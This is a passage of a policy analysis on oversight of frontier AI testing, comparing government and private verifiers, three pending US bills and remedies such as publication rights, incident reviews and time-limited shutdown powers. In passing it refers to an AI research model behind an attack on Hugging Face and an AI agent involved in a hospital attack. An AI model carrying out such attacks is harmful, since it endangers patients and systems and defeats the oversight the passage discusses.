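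Government testers avoid the problem of who pays. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that there are only about five frontier laboratories, so the government could assess them faster and more independently than a private testing industry that would have to start from nothing. But the government would need to fund enough testers. The institute was commenting on a June draft law that would have required CAISI to test models before release but given it no power to block them. If CAISI missed a deadline, it would have lost the chance to finish testing. With CAISI's present budget, developers might often have been able to release a model without a completed test by waiting for the deadline to pass.

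Government testing would not have protected anyone from the political pressure of 2026 either, because government testers are most exposed to the politicians who control them. Private verifiers are most exposed to the companies that pay them. This difference is a good reason to have both, with each able to see the other's results.

### The bills before Congress

Besides the AI Kill Switch Act, three proposals to regulate frontier models were pending in Congress in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They would also leave stronger state laws in place. They differ most in who would do the testing.

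| Proposal | Stage | Who tests | What the government could do | Is the tester separate from the decision-maker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | House bill, since revised | Private verifiers | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards | Yes |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December | Private verifiers | Refuse the approval that a model would need before release | Yes |
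| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in the House | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards, block releases and limit how fast capabilities grow | No, both are in government |

Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would license verifiers to assess the largest developers every six months. The government could hold the verifiers accountable for their work by threatening to revoke their licences, but it would depend on them for most of its evidence.

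The SAFE AI Act would give the testers much more power than AISI or CAISI has ever had. They could examine a model before the company used it internally. Had the act been in force, they might have caught the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. CAISI could also require companies to keep humans meaningfully involved in AI research, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated research.

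This also makes oversight of the evaluators more important. The commerce secretary would decide whether to block a model on the advice of the government's own evaluators. A clear statute would settle legal doubts like those about the order against Fable, but it wouldn't stop a secretary from treating a disfavoured company more harshly. The bill would be safer if the secretary had to publish reasons for each decision and the evaluators could publish their findings separately.

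The June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act included a different check, which would have let state attorneys general ask for all the non-public information from audits and share the power to enforce the law. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026), one of the draft's sponsors, argued that this would keep the federal government from being "a single point of failure". The drawback is that up to 50 more offices would hold sensitive documents, though a state could receive a summary of the findings without the technical details.

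None of the three bills is close to becoming law, and only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer. If Congress passed it, the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the act's other measures would take 18 months to start. The government would then have its strongest emergency power long before the regular testing that should inform its use.

### What each remedy would fix, and what it would cost

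A founding statute mainly protects an institute from its own government. CAISI lost two directors in 2026. Legislators could give the director a fixed term and forbid ministers to edit findings. A law that only gave the institute a name and a budget would make it harder to abolish but wouldn't protect it from political pressure. Passing a statute takes time, and the institute would lose some flexibility. AISI moved into new areas of research quickly because nobody had to amend an Act first, so Parliament should set out the institute's independence in specific terms but define its subject broadly.

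A guaranteed right to publish would help prevent testers from withholding findings to keep a developer friendly, and officials from ordering a halt to publication, as White House officials reportedly did in June. The institute might publish its overall results within a month of a model's release. The developer could ask it to remove trade secrets and unfixed flaws, but not an unwelcome conclusion. Some companies would probably share less or stop volunteering their models. AISI kept its access to OpenAI's models after publishing its damaging report on GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that the risk is manageable, but one case is weak evidence. A legal right of access would make the right to publish much safer.

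Officials may have good reasons to say very little during an emergency, but delayed disclosure would stop that secrecy from becoming permanent. The government would have to publish its main evidence, its decisions and a record of its contacts with the developer by a fixed date, say 90 days after the emergency ended. After the hospital attack, the published record would show whether the tester had given bad advice or the health secretary had ignored good advice. Officials might write less down if they knew that others would read it, so the rule would also need to require them to keep a record. Because the department will nearly always want an extension, someone outside it should have to approve any delay.

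Cooling-off periods address the risk that testers go easy on a future employer. They also make hiring harder for an institute that already pays less than the companies do, since a researcher may not join if leaving means a year without work. The institute could pay people while they wait, but paying ten leavers for six months would cost as much as employing five more testers for a year. A narrower rule would apply only to senior staff and to companies they had tested or negotiated with. The length of the ban also matters, since a 12-month ban would have made little difference to Matt Clifford, who joined Anthropic a year after leaving Downing Street.

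For people who move from a frontier developer to an institute, a period of recusal makes more sense than a ban. A former Anthropic researcher could run CAISI while somebody else signed off on its tests of Anthropic's models. That would have addressed the stated concern about Collin Burns without losing Burns's expertise.

Independent incident reviews would stop institutes from being the only judges of their own mistakes. AISI asked METR to review its July test, but METR had to agree on the scope with AISI. A standing investigator, like those for air accidents, could set its own scope, demand documents and interview the managers who approved the internet access. Unlike METR, it would not need good relations with developers. Staffing would be the main difficulty, because few experts can reconstruct what an AI agent did over several days, and most of them already work for the companies or the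 institutes. Britain and the United States might have too few serious incidents to keep separate teams busy, so they could share one.

Security-cleared outside reviewers are the best way to make secret testing accountable, because they can check the work without revealing it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it, and that nobody outside can catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models first. These centres already have cleared staff and secure buildings, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

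The extra step would take time and money, and the government has the model for at most 30 days. The centres also get much of their work from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be better at catching technical mistakes, or too much sympathy for a company, than at resisting pressure from the department. Congress could add cleared reviewers from the Government Accountability Office, which works for the legislature. The federation also has a cheaper proposal, which is for NIST to publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners. This would make favouritism easier to detect without revealing anything about the tests.

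Time limits on emergency powers would make it harder for a government to use a crisis to gain lasting leverage over a company. After lifting the controls on Fable, the commerce secretary kept the right to bring them back. Britain's emergency regulations, by contrast, expire after seven days unless Parliament approves them. A similar rule for shutting down a model could require written findings from an independent tester before any extension, and let the developer challenge the order in court. A developer might then try to stall until the order expired, and the model could come back online while the danger remained, so officials should be able to renew the order as often as the evidence justifies. If the health secretary had banned the hospital agent on Sunday night, the government would have had until the following Sunday to show Parliament why the ban should continue.
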